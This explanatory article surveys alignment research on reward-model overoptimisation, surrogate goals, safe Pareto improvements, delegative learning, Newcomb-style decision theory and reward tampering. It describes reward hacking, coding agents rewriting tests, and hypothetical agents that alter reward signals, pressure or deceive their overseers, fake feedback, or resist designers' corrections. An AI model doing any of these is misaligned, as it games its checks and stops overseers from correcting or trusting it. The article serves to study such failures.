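Language models made this test practical. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a language model to score highly on it. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, which is expensive to collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

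They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold score R followed these curves:

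best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall.

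Gao and colleagues used Garrabrant's types to interpret their results. Regressional effects explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start. Extremal effects mainly explain the gold score's later fall, which β governs. For instance, a proxy trained on examples in which longer answers were always better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

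This interpretation assumes that the noise does not have heavy tails. When it does, enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, and the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from those errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that some language models can then reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, even with a penalty on KL divergence. The regressional type is therefore not always benign. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which supports the extremal explanation for models of that kind. But *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards in which the gold score rose and then collapsed, so a curve of this shape does not prove that the cause is extremal.

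The pattern has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for best-of-n and similar methods, the true score either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, developers can look for the single peak and stop there, as Garrabrant's advice on extremal effects suggests.

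Another remedy is to collect new human judgements as the language model changes, and retrain the reward model on them. According to the 2022 formula, dividing the optimisation into *k* rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score, but does not reduce the regressional part. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

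In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias asked in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how much the amount of data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and let them choose from up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest multiplies M by 500 but raises √(log M) by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain there. The tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. These results bear mainly on model insufficiency, since the proxies had learned from too few examples to be reliable far from ordinary answers.

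A month later, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) described an even simpler extremal failure. A language model gives a good answer, worth 0, or one of several bad ones, worth −1. An automated judge mistakenly gives the bad answers a positive score. Suppose that score is 1 and the model gives a bad answer 1% of the time. The judge is then right about 99% of ordinary answers, so checking a sample may not reveal the error. Optimisation multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e^β, where β is now the strength of optimisation. At β = 10, the share of bad answers rises from 1% to more than 99%. Garrabrant had made the same point in 2017, when he wrote that extreme proxy values can be rare enough to coincide with low true values without spoiling the overall correlation.

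Dandapanthula and colleagues proposed asking experts to check the answers an optimised model could plausibly give, instead of the current model's usual answers. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with these answers reduced the problem, but correcting it with the usual answers did not.

### Surface features and manipulated judges

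Causal failures are easier to see when the proxy rewards an answer's stylistic features. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to satisfy lists of criteria, such as good organisation. A cheap AI judge gave the rewards. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the same model on questions from a different source. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell almost 22 points from its peak.

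A judge with a constant bias could not produce curves that move in opposite directions, so Yang and colleagues concluded that the models were exploiting the weaker judge. For example, a model that begins every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well organised" whatever the answer contains. This is a causal failure, like the high heels. But the stronger judge's score also rose at first, so the early training had produced real improvement. When the researchers left out a random half of the criteria at each step, the largest model's average science score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%, though this was still 16 points below its peak.

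The legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026) showed no such improvement. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, a proxy based on surface features rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. Training lengthened the model's answers until they reached the length limit. One would expect a flat true reward when a system changes the proxy without affecting the goal.

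Several researchers have tried versions of Garrabrant's causal remedy, mostly on answer length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) found that a reward model trained to ignore irrelevant features performed better than an ordinary one with a penalty for long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model whose average scores hardly vary with length. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias at a time can redirect the optimisation towards others. Checking whether length causes quality is not enough if the system can switch to formatting or flattery.

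The reward-model experiments thus show extremal failures most clearly. Regressional effects appear throughout, and causal ones appear where the proxy rewards style. None of the experiments clearly shows the adversarial type, but the reason given in 2022 for setting it aside, that models were too weak, no longer holds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by what the system exploits, from superficial features of an answer to the judge and finally the test environment. The last category includes coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

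*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) separates systems that exploit a fixed evaluation from systems that weaken the evaluation, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. Better evaluation helps against the first kind. The paper presents its account of the second kind as a conjecture. Rewriting a test manipulates a proxy, but Garrabrant's adversarial type also requires an agent with its own goal, and reward scores alone are not enough to show that a system has one.

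## Round one: the five other winners

The other five winners of the first round were Tobias Baumann of FRI, Caspar Oesterheld, Vanessa Kosoy, Alex Mennen and John Maxwell, who received $2,000 each. Four of them wrote about an agent that has to deal with another agent, such as a blackmailer, an advisor or a predictor.

### A decoy for blackmailers

An AI system that controls money or infrastructure is worth blackmailing. If it cares about what people want, the most effective threat may be to hurt people. The system can hand over the resources, or it can refuse and risk the blackmailer carrying out the threat. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann tried to prevent the harm from carried-out threats, but not the loss of resources when the system gives in.

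In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Before he does, Alice adds a meaningless *surrogate goal* to her utility function, changing it from U to U + V, where V is a heavy penalty if anyone makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make a sphere instead of threatening her life. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a sphere and she stays alive.

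In an example with invented numbers, Bob demands 10 units of money and always carries out his threat if Alice refuses. Killing her and making the sphere each cost him 5 units.

| | Alice pays | Alice refuses a death threat | Alice refuses a sphere threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, by her original goals | −10 | −100 | 0 |
| Bob | +10 | −5 | −5 |

Suppose Alice gives in 60% of the time, whichever threat Bob makes. Bob then expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 from either threat, so he loses nothing by switching to the sphere. By her original goals, Alice expects to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46 if Bob threatens her life, but only 6 if he threatens to make the sphere.

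This works only if Alice takes the sphere as seriously as her life. If she gave in to sphere threats 30% of the time, they would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 to Bob, and he would go back to death threats. Baumann therefore wanted the change to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. Alice would face more extortion if it made threats more attractive, and if it made them less attractive, threateners might punish her for adopting it by targeting her original goals.

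Neutrality is hard to achieve because it depends on circumstances. Death threats are illegal and sphere threats are not, and advances in mining could make platinum cheap. Baumann added several other conditions:

- The surrogate goal should not affect Alice's ordinary life. A very rare object helps, and so does a penalty that applies only to spheres made as part of a threat. But Alice then has to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.
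- One threat should not hit both goals. "Prevent murder" would be a poor surrogate, since a death threat would target it along with Alice's life.
- The penalty should grow with the size of the sphere. Otherwise, Bob might raise the stakes by adding a death threat.

The main weakness is credibility, because Bob's choice depends on what he believes about Alice's goals. Once she has changed them, she has a reason to keep the change secret, since nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. Baumann hoped that advanced AI systems could verify each other's goals by simulation, or that developers would build in a surrogate goal from the start. If Bob thinks the sphere is a bluff, he threatens Alice's life as before, and she is no worse off than without the surrogate.

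Yudkowsky had independently described a similar idea and rejected it because, after the change, Alice would really hate platinum spheres, so she would have a reason to protect herself with another surrogate or to remove the first one. Baumann answered that Alice could also care about keeping her new utility function, though it was unclear how to implement this.

Mowshowitz and colleagues called adding failsafes to an AI's utility function promising and were happy to see a more detailed treatment. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (FRI's later name), Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's post first published and named it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann added that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is, which makes neutrality even harder.

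### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld later developed the idea into a mathematical theory with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for *safe* Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off however the players would otherwise have behaved.

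In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it or refrain. The first number in each cell is the row country's payoff.

| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both send an army and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war, worth −3 to each. Demanding it without armies would do no harm and would be worth 1 to each. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both send armies.

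The two parliaments can do better by changing their instructions. Each tells its commission to stay unarmed but to treat a double demand as if it were worth −3, provided that the other parliament gives the same instruction. Otherwise, the commission sends the army and demands the desert. When both parliaments give this instruction, their commissions face the same table as before. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country really receives 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before.

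The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options does not affect their other choices. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, the new instructions cannot leave either country worse off, however the parliaments expect their commissions to play, so neither parliament has to estimate the risk of war. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each side demands with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

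People may not play two such games the same way, because the names of the options can affect their choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that there is no relevant context of this kind. Oesterheld later identified another gap. The new instructions are better than the default, but a country that can bind its commission has other options and might prefer one of them to both.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extended the theory to agents that do assign probabilities to each other's behaviour. Under some assumptions about these beliefs, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk lists several assumptions behind this result that researchers still need to relax or understand better, including that agents can verify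 what others would have done in different circumstances.

The agenda also discusses a form of moral hazard. If conflict becomes harmless, agents may demand more, just as insured drivers may take more risks. One proposed condition is that an agent should make the same demands it would make if the other side had refused to take part. Timing may also matter. An AI with a surrogate goal has something to lose from a threat, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If it settles its demands before adopting the surrogate goal, it may lack that reason.

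Other recent work is about what players have to be able to promise. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) covers promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, November 2026) adds payments between the players.

Their example is based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and each gets −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, but never does because swerving is always better for the second driver.

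Instead of playing directly, the drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and commit to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the first dares, the second concedes, and the first pays the second 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery that leads to a real crash 5 times in 12 and to both swerving otherwise, which is worth −2 to each. For every outcome that could occur in the original game, the new payoff is

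new payoff = 0.5 × old payoff + 2.5

This formula never lowers a payoff, because the highest old payoff is 5. It also leaves each driver's preferences between gambles unchanged, so the drivers have no obvious reason to write anything other than what they would have done on the road. In randomly generated games, safe improvements were substantially more common and larger with payments than with earlier methods.

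### Surrogate goals in language models

The theory assumes that an agent can take a surrogate threat exactly as seriously as a real one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can do this. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will spend money spreading damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

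Before the test, the researchers added instructions to correct two problems with the models' ordinary behaviour. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made identical responses trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers then sampled each model 20 times per scenario.

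They compared three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning the model on examples. The third had three steps, each in a separate conversation. A model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the equivalent real threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version. In the last step, the model was not told that the original threat was harmless. If it had been, it might have refused more often, giving threateners a reason to go back to real threats.

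Fine-tuning came closest to matching the responses to real threats. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt was far behind. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

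These results show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike when the only choice is to give in or refuse. They come from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Oesterheld and colleagues did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it, which was the main difficulty in Baumann's post. Real targets also have more than two options. A restaurant owner could answer false rumours with an advertising campaign, but the equivalent response to burning money is unclear.

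### Learning without falling into traps

Kosoy won for three posts on *delegative reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which works only if the agent survives its errors. Suppose a machine has a red lever and a blue lever. One gives the agent 1 point a day and the other breaks the machine permanently, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

If the agent tries red first and red is the trap, it earns nothing from then on, while the best policy earns 1 point a day, so its regret after T days is T. The same happens if it tries blue first and blue is the trap. Pulling neither lever also gives a regret of T, and choosing at random gives an expected regret of T/2. No learning rule can do better, because the agent can only find the trap by pulling a lever, and pulling the wrong one is irreversible. Standard regret bounds mostly avoid the problem by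 assuming the agent can start again after each attempt.

Kosoy let the agent hand a decision to an advisor. In an earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor knew both the environment and the reward, and the agent knew neither. The proof needed the strong assumption that the advisor was more likely to choose the best action than any other. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy let the agent see the reward and assumed much less about the advisor, who only had to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one.

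With a third lever, the agent can outperform its advisor. Suppose a green lever is always safe and gives half a point. The advisor pulls green on most days, red occasionally and blue never. The agent delegates until it has seen the advisor pull red and earn a full point. On each green day it earns half a point less than red would have given, but afterwards it pulls red every day and earns more than the advisor.

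The general method starts with a list of hypotheses about the environment, each with a probability. At regular intervals, the agent draws one at random according to these probabilities and plans as if it were true, a standard technique called Thompson sampling. A separate routine checks whether each planned action is safe. If the agent cannot yet tell, it delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. The agent also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable or have led it to recommend unsafe actions.

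Kosoy proved that the expected number of delegations is small and that regret grows more slowly than time, even though the agent has only one life. If regret grew like the square root of the number of steps, the agent would lose 10 points over 100 steps and 100 points over 10,000, so its average loss would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 points a step. Kosoy's bound has a different rate and applies to an agent that gives later rewards less weight, but the average loss still approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient.

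The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the true environment is on the agent's list. It allows for corrupted states, in which the reward and the advisor are no longer reliable, as long as an uncorrupted advisor avoids them.

One reader thought the result covered only *ergodic* environments, which have no traps because an agent can always get back to where it was. The reader pointed to a step in which Kosoy discards unreachable states, but that step removes only states the agent can't reach from its starting point. An agent can reach a trap but can't leave it, so the step doesn't rule out traps.

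The more serious weakness is what the method requires of the advisor. Kosoy called this requirement unrealistic for humans and unsuited to the use she ultimately had in mind, AI that helps prevent catastrophes. If people could already recognise and avoid every catastrophic action, they would have much less need for such an AI. She followed the post in November 2017 with others on catastrophe mitigation and on why the method fails in arbitrary environments.

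The judges thought it "obviously important" to prove performance bounds for agents that learn goals from each other. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced a formal version of the work. It acknowledged that this version made many unrealistic simplifications, but reported that Kosoy believed it already captured some of the problem's most essential features. The work became part of the wider research programme that won her the third round.

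Developers of language models often use a safeguard that takes less effort than consulting an advisor. They penalise a model for moving too far from a base model that predicts human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can fail when the base model only predicts what a trusted person would do. In unfamiliar situations, it may assign a fairly high probability to an action that a careful person would never take. Kosoy's agent asks the advisor in those situations, which is safer if the advisor is available and knows the answer.

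### Newcomb's problem and trained systems

Oesterheld won for a post and a paper on how trained systems and prediction markets would handle *Newcomb's problem*. In this puzzle, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty.

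*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking one box is strong evidence that it is full:

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential agent takes one box. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action can bring about. The money is already in place, so if the opaque box is full with probability *q*, the comparison is

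one box: q × $1,000,000

both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for any *q*, so a causal agent takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. Philosophers have argued about this for decades. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asked the more practical question of which decision theory a given AI design would follow.

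The agent in the paper tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer, as in reinforcement learning. The overseer scores each choice by its expected value, and the result depends on what the overseer looks at.

Suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes. An evidential overseer gives 990,000 points for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. The agent's choice directly determines the score, so a causal agent and an evidential agent both take one box. If the overseer is causal, taking both boxes always scores 1,000 points more, so both kinds of agent take both. In either case, the agent follows the overseer's decision theory.

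If the overseer looks inside the boxes and awards a point for every dollar the agent actually gets, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with points instead of dollars. A causal agent then takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, whatever the overseer thinks about decision theory. A developer who cares which choice the agent makes therefore needs to consider both how the agent reasons and what information its rewards are based on.

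The post applied a similar analysis to *futarchy*, a form of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. Voters choose a measure of national welfare, and prediction markets choose the policies. Traders bet on what welfare will be if the government adopts a particular policy, and the bets are cancelled if it doesn't. The price therefore estimates E(U | a), the expected welfare given that the policy is adopted. The government picks the policy with the highest price, so it follows the evidential rule. In Newcomb's problem, the market for taking one box would trade near $990,000 and the market for taking both near $11,000.

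The same rule can mislead a government. Suppose the government builds shelters only when it has secret evidence of a coming war. Building them is then a sign of war, so the market may predict low welfare under that policy even though shelters would save lives.

The judges found Oesterheld's results interesting. The journal *Synthese* received Oesterheld's paper on 17 January 2018, two days after the prize results, and accepted it 13 months later.

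The paper leaves open which theory an agent would learn by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a follow-up by Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues, studied agents that learn the average reward of each action. In this setting, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcomes of the agent's random choices. Suppose the agent takes one box 90% of the time and both boxes 10% of the time. The opaque box is full equally often whichever action the agent takes, so the agent finds that taking both earns $1,000 more on average. It gradually takes both more often, so the predictor fills the box less often and the agent earns less.

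Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action in that policy must be a best response when the predictor expects that policy. Always taking one box does not meet this condition. The learner may therefore be unable to settle on the most profitable policy, and in some environments it does not settle at all.

### Being predictable, and reading another agent's goals

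Mennen's first post deals with a related difficulty, in which an agent is harmed by being cleverer than those who need to trust it. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a weak reasoner, and the agent can work out exactly what the predictor has done. The agent then knows what is in the opaque box and has every reason to take both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty, and one that cannot follow the agent's reasoning at all has no basis for trusting it.

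Mennen suggested that the stronger agent could commit to using a weaker system of reasoning for such decisions. If the agent reasons in a powerful mathematical theory that the other party has no grounds to accept, it can restrict itself to a simpler theory that the other party can prove sound. The other party can then rely on the agent's conclusions without matching its abilities. The agent has to make this commitment early, and through a process simple enough for the other party to check.

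This means the agent gives up every conclusion that it can reach only with the stronger theory. It also has to prove that it has restricted itself, which is another form of the credibility problem in Baumann's post. Verification is still a central assumption in recent work on safe Pareto improvements, where agents bargain well only if they can check each other's commitments.

The second post was about learning the goals of simple agents. In the comments under the results, Mennen recalled having the idea at a summer programme in 2017 and developing it later. The post began with how to learn a concept that a system has been trained to recognise, then moved on to learning the rules of a game from an agent that plays it. Games are a convenient test because researchers know the rules and can check the answer. The judges called the post a potentially good step towards aligning real AI systems.

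Moving from games to people is difficult because there is no known set of human values to check the results against, and because people make mistakes. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and play well. A paper that Stuart Armstrong submitted in the second round proved that, in general, behaviour reveals nothing about what a person wants without assumptions beyond the data, and that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Researchers can avoid this problem with an agent trained on a known game only because they already know roughly how well it plays and what it was trained to do.

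### The essay with the unpopular proposal

In the title of Maxwell's essay, "Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration", an *ontology* is the set of concepts a system uses to describe the world. A household robot that represents a kitchen only as coloured dots has no concept of a child or a hot stove, so its owner cannot tell it to keep the child away from the stove. Programmers would never finish writing out the concepts by hand. Autogeneration means that software would develop them itself.

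The judges gave the award for the essay's philosophical ideas, which they called "intriguing on their own", not for the software design that Slepnev criticised in the dispute over top-down planning.

Another difficulty with any approach of this kind is that a concept that helps software describe its data may differ from the human concept it resembles. The robot's concept of a child could cover every child in its training examples but leave out a child in a Halloween costume. Language models have since learned a huge number of concepts from text without anyone listing them, so generating an ontology is now much less of an obstacle than in 2017. Developers still have to check that a model's concepts match the human ones in unusual cases, where mistakes can do the most harm.

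## Round two: corrupted reward and the other winners

The five awards in the second round ran from $5,000 down to $1,000 in steps of $1,000. Everitt and Hutter, Stuart Armstrong and Alex Zhu wrote about how an AI system can try to learn what people want and still get it wrong. Garrabrant and Kosoy wrote more about systems that become dangerous as they get better at pursuing a goal.

### Where a reward can go wrong

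Everitt, who worked at DeepMind and the Australian National University, and Hutter won first prize with a 67-page paper, which one commenter complained was already in the works. They kept revising it after the award. The June 2018 version, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), sorts the ways a learning agent can end up pursuing something its designer did not want and suggests remedies.

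"History-based" means the agent chooses each action based on everything it has done and observed. It cannot see the state of the world directly. A household robot, for example, gets camera images but does not know what is behind a closed door. "Bayesian" means the agent assigns a probability to each world on a list of possible worlds and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It then follows the policy with the highest expected utility. No practical system reasons this well, but Everitt and Hutter expected systems to come closer to this ideal as they became more intelligent.

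Standard models put the agent outside its environment, like a player at a chessboard. Everitt and Hutter also let the environment change the agent, so an action can damage the program that chooses the next action or rewrite the agent's goal.

They defined misalignment as the average gap between the agent's utility and the designer's, on a common scale, over the futures that the agent's behaviour leads to. It follows that

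value to the designer ≥ agent's success by its own standard − misalignment

If an agent scores 1 by its own standard and its misalignment is 0.2, it is worth at least 0.8 to the designer. With a misalignment of 1.5, that lower limit falls to −0.5. A badly misaligned system can still be useful if it is too weak to pursue its goal very far, and Everitt and Hutter thought this described most AI systems of the time. A commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's results post noted that the definition compares the two utilities under a single policy. Low misalignment therefore does not show that the agent and the designer would choose the same policy.

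To find sources of misalignment, Everitt and Hutter drew a diagram of everything between the state of the world and the agent's reward. For each part, they asked whether it could be wrong or given misleading input, and whether the agent could change it.

| What fails | Example | Real or invented |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function is wrong from the start | In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent went round in a small circle hitting the same targets instead of winning the race | Real |
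| The agent changes the reward function | An agent that receives wireless updates writes its own update, which always gives the maximum reward | Invented |
| The agent changes the reward signal | A robot with a reward button on its head bangs its head against a wall | Invented |
| The agent corrupts its observations | A surveillance system rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras | Invented |
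| The agent puts pressure on the person giving the reward | A robot threatens to break one of its owner's vinyl records for every low score | Invented |
| The person misreads the situation | A robot hand takes up a position where it only looks as if it is holding an object | Real |
| The agent corrupts the training data | An AI that runs a city submits its own votes through the residents' feedback page | Invented |
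| The agent damages itself | An AI that is improving its own code changes its goal by mistake | Invented |

Everitt and Hutter's real examples involve agents that exploited a badly chosen reward or a person's limited view. They had no example of an AI system that had deliberately tampered with its own reward, though they mentioned experiments in which electrodes stimulated the pleasure centres of rats.

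### When tampering pays

Suppose a robot can earn up to 1 point an hour for collecting litter, and a program inside it calculates the points from its camera images. Litter is scarce, so collecting it earns an average of 0.6 points an hour. The robot could instead spend three hours finding where its memory stores the points, and then record 1 point every hour.

| | Points in 10 hours | Points in 100 hours | Litter collected |
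|---|---|---|---|
| Collect litter | 6 | 60 | All the robot can find |
| Alter the points | 7 | 97 | None |

A robot that maximises its reward will alter that reward if it knows how. Capping the reward does not help, because the robot never goes above the cap.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy was to change what the agent maximises. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the points it will receive. Under *simulation optimisation*, the agent imagines where each plan would lead and scores the imagined events with the reward function it has now:

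ordinary learner: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

simulation optimisation: R(h₁) + R(h₂) + R(h₃) + …

Here R is the current reward function, and each *h* is the imagined history up to that step. Both versions can give later steps less weight. The plan to alter the points now scores 0, because the imagined camera images show no litter going into the bag and R does not depend on what is in the robot's memory. Collecting litter still scores 6.

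This remedy requires an agent with an explicit model of the world. Many practical agents only learn which actions tend to bring reward, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to protect those. The remedy also doesn't stop the robot from fooling its camera. If the robot can spend three hours building a screen that shows litter going into bags, R will award 7 points for the pictures. And if R rewarded the wrong thing from the start, the agent will still pursue it.

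An agent that foresees that its goal might change will protect the goal it has, because a future version with a different goal would serve the present goal badly. It will resist hackers, but also designers who want to correct a mistake. An agent that assumes it will always follow its present plan has no such reason to resist, so it is easier to correct. However, it may be careless with its own code and may build helper programs that do not accept corrections. If the only goal of either kind of agent is to get points, it will not protect its reward function, because points from an altered function count just as much.

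### Data about other situations

A person could give the reward directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The robot would then have no program to fool, but it could threaten, drug or deceive the person. Everitt and Hutter found more problems than solutions in this arrangement, and preferred one in which the agent has a *reward predictor*, a component that keeps learning from people what they want. Reward models serve this purpose in the training of language models.

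What the predictor can learn depends on the kind of data it gets. Suppose a robot receives the maximum reward whenever it is in a certain cupboard. The cupboard may be a good place, or something in it may be interfering with the robot's reward receiver. Both explanations predict the same rewards, so the robot cannot tell which is right, however long it stays. Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had proved a general version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They also showed that, even under strong simplifying assumptions, an agent that reasons carefully about possible corruption can still do almost as badly as possible.

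Everitt and Hutter proposed using *decoupled* data, which is information about a situation that the agent can get while it is somewhere else. If the owner says in the kitchen that the cupboard is worth 0, and says so again in the hall, the robot has two reports that contradict the signal inside the cupboard and can conclude that the signal is corrupt. With enough data of this kind, an agent can work out the true reward even if some of the data is wrong. Everitt and Hutter gave several examples. A person's choice gives information about the future it leads to, a comparison of two past events gives information about the past, and a story can describe a situation that has never happened.

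Decoupled data can teach the predictor that tampering is bad, but this does not deter an agent that maximises the points it receives, because the agent can overwrite any penalty once it controls the points. Everitt and Hutter therefore included simulation optimisation in all their final designs.

An agent may also want to corrupt the data itself. The AI that runs the city might accept low scores for a week if a flood of fake votes would eventually persuade the predictor that residents love everything it does. Everitt and Hutter described several ways to remove this motive:

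- The AI judges its plans using only the votes it already has, so next week's fake votes gain it nothing. But its goal changes with every new batch of votes, and it may never finish anything, like someone who keeps making dentist's appointments and cancelling them at the last moment. If this AI also protects its present goal, it has a reason to stop residents from voting.
- The AI and the predictor form a single Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner cannot plan to become more confident of something, because it knows that it cast the fake votes and learns nothing from them.
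- If the predictor is separate and more gullible, the designers forbid plans that would shift its beliefs on average. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that residents want a new road. The AI may run a survey that will move this to 80% or 20% with equal probability, since the average is still 50%. It may not carry out a plan that is certain to move it to 90%.
- The AI works out how residents would have voted if it had followed some fixed default policy, and learns from those hypothetical votes. Nothing it actually does can change them.

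The reader who had questioned the definition of misalignment also saw a problem with the last option. If the default policy is to do nothing, the AI has to learn from an imaginary world where confused programmers are trying to repair it.

The same reader thought that decoupled data left the main problem unsolved. An agent can learn a lot about what people want in ordinary situations, and even hear about some unusual ones, yet still misjudge a situation nobody has mentioned. In the city, thousands of honest votes on roads and schools do not settle how the AI should judge a drug that makes people content with bad roads and schools. Two predictors could make the same prediction for every vote so far but different predictions about the drug. The reader concluded that the difficulty lies partly in how an agent interprets its data.

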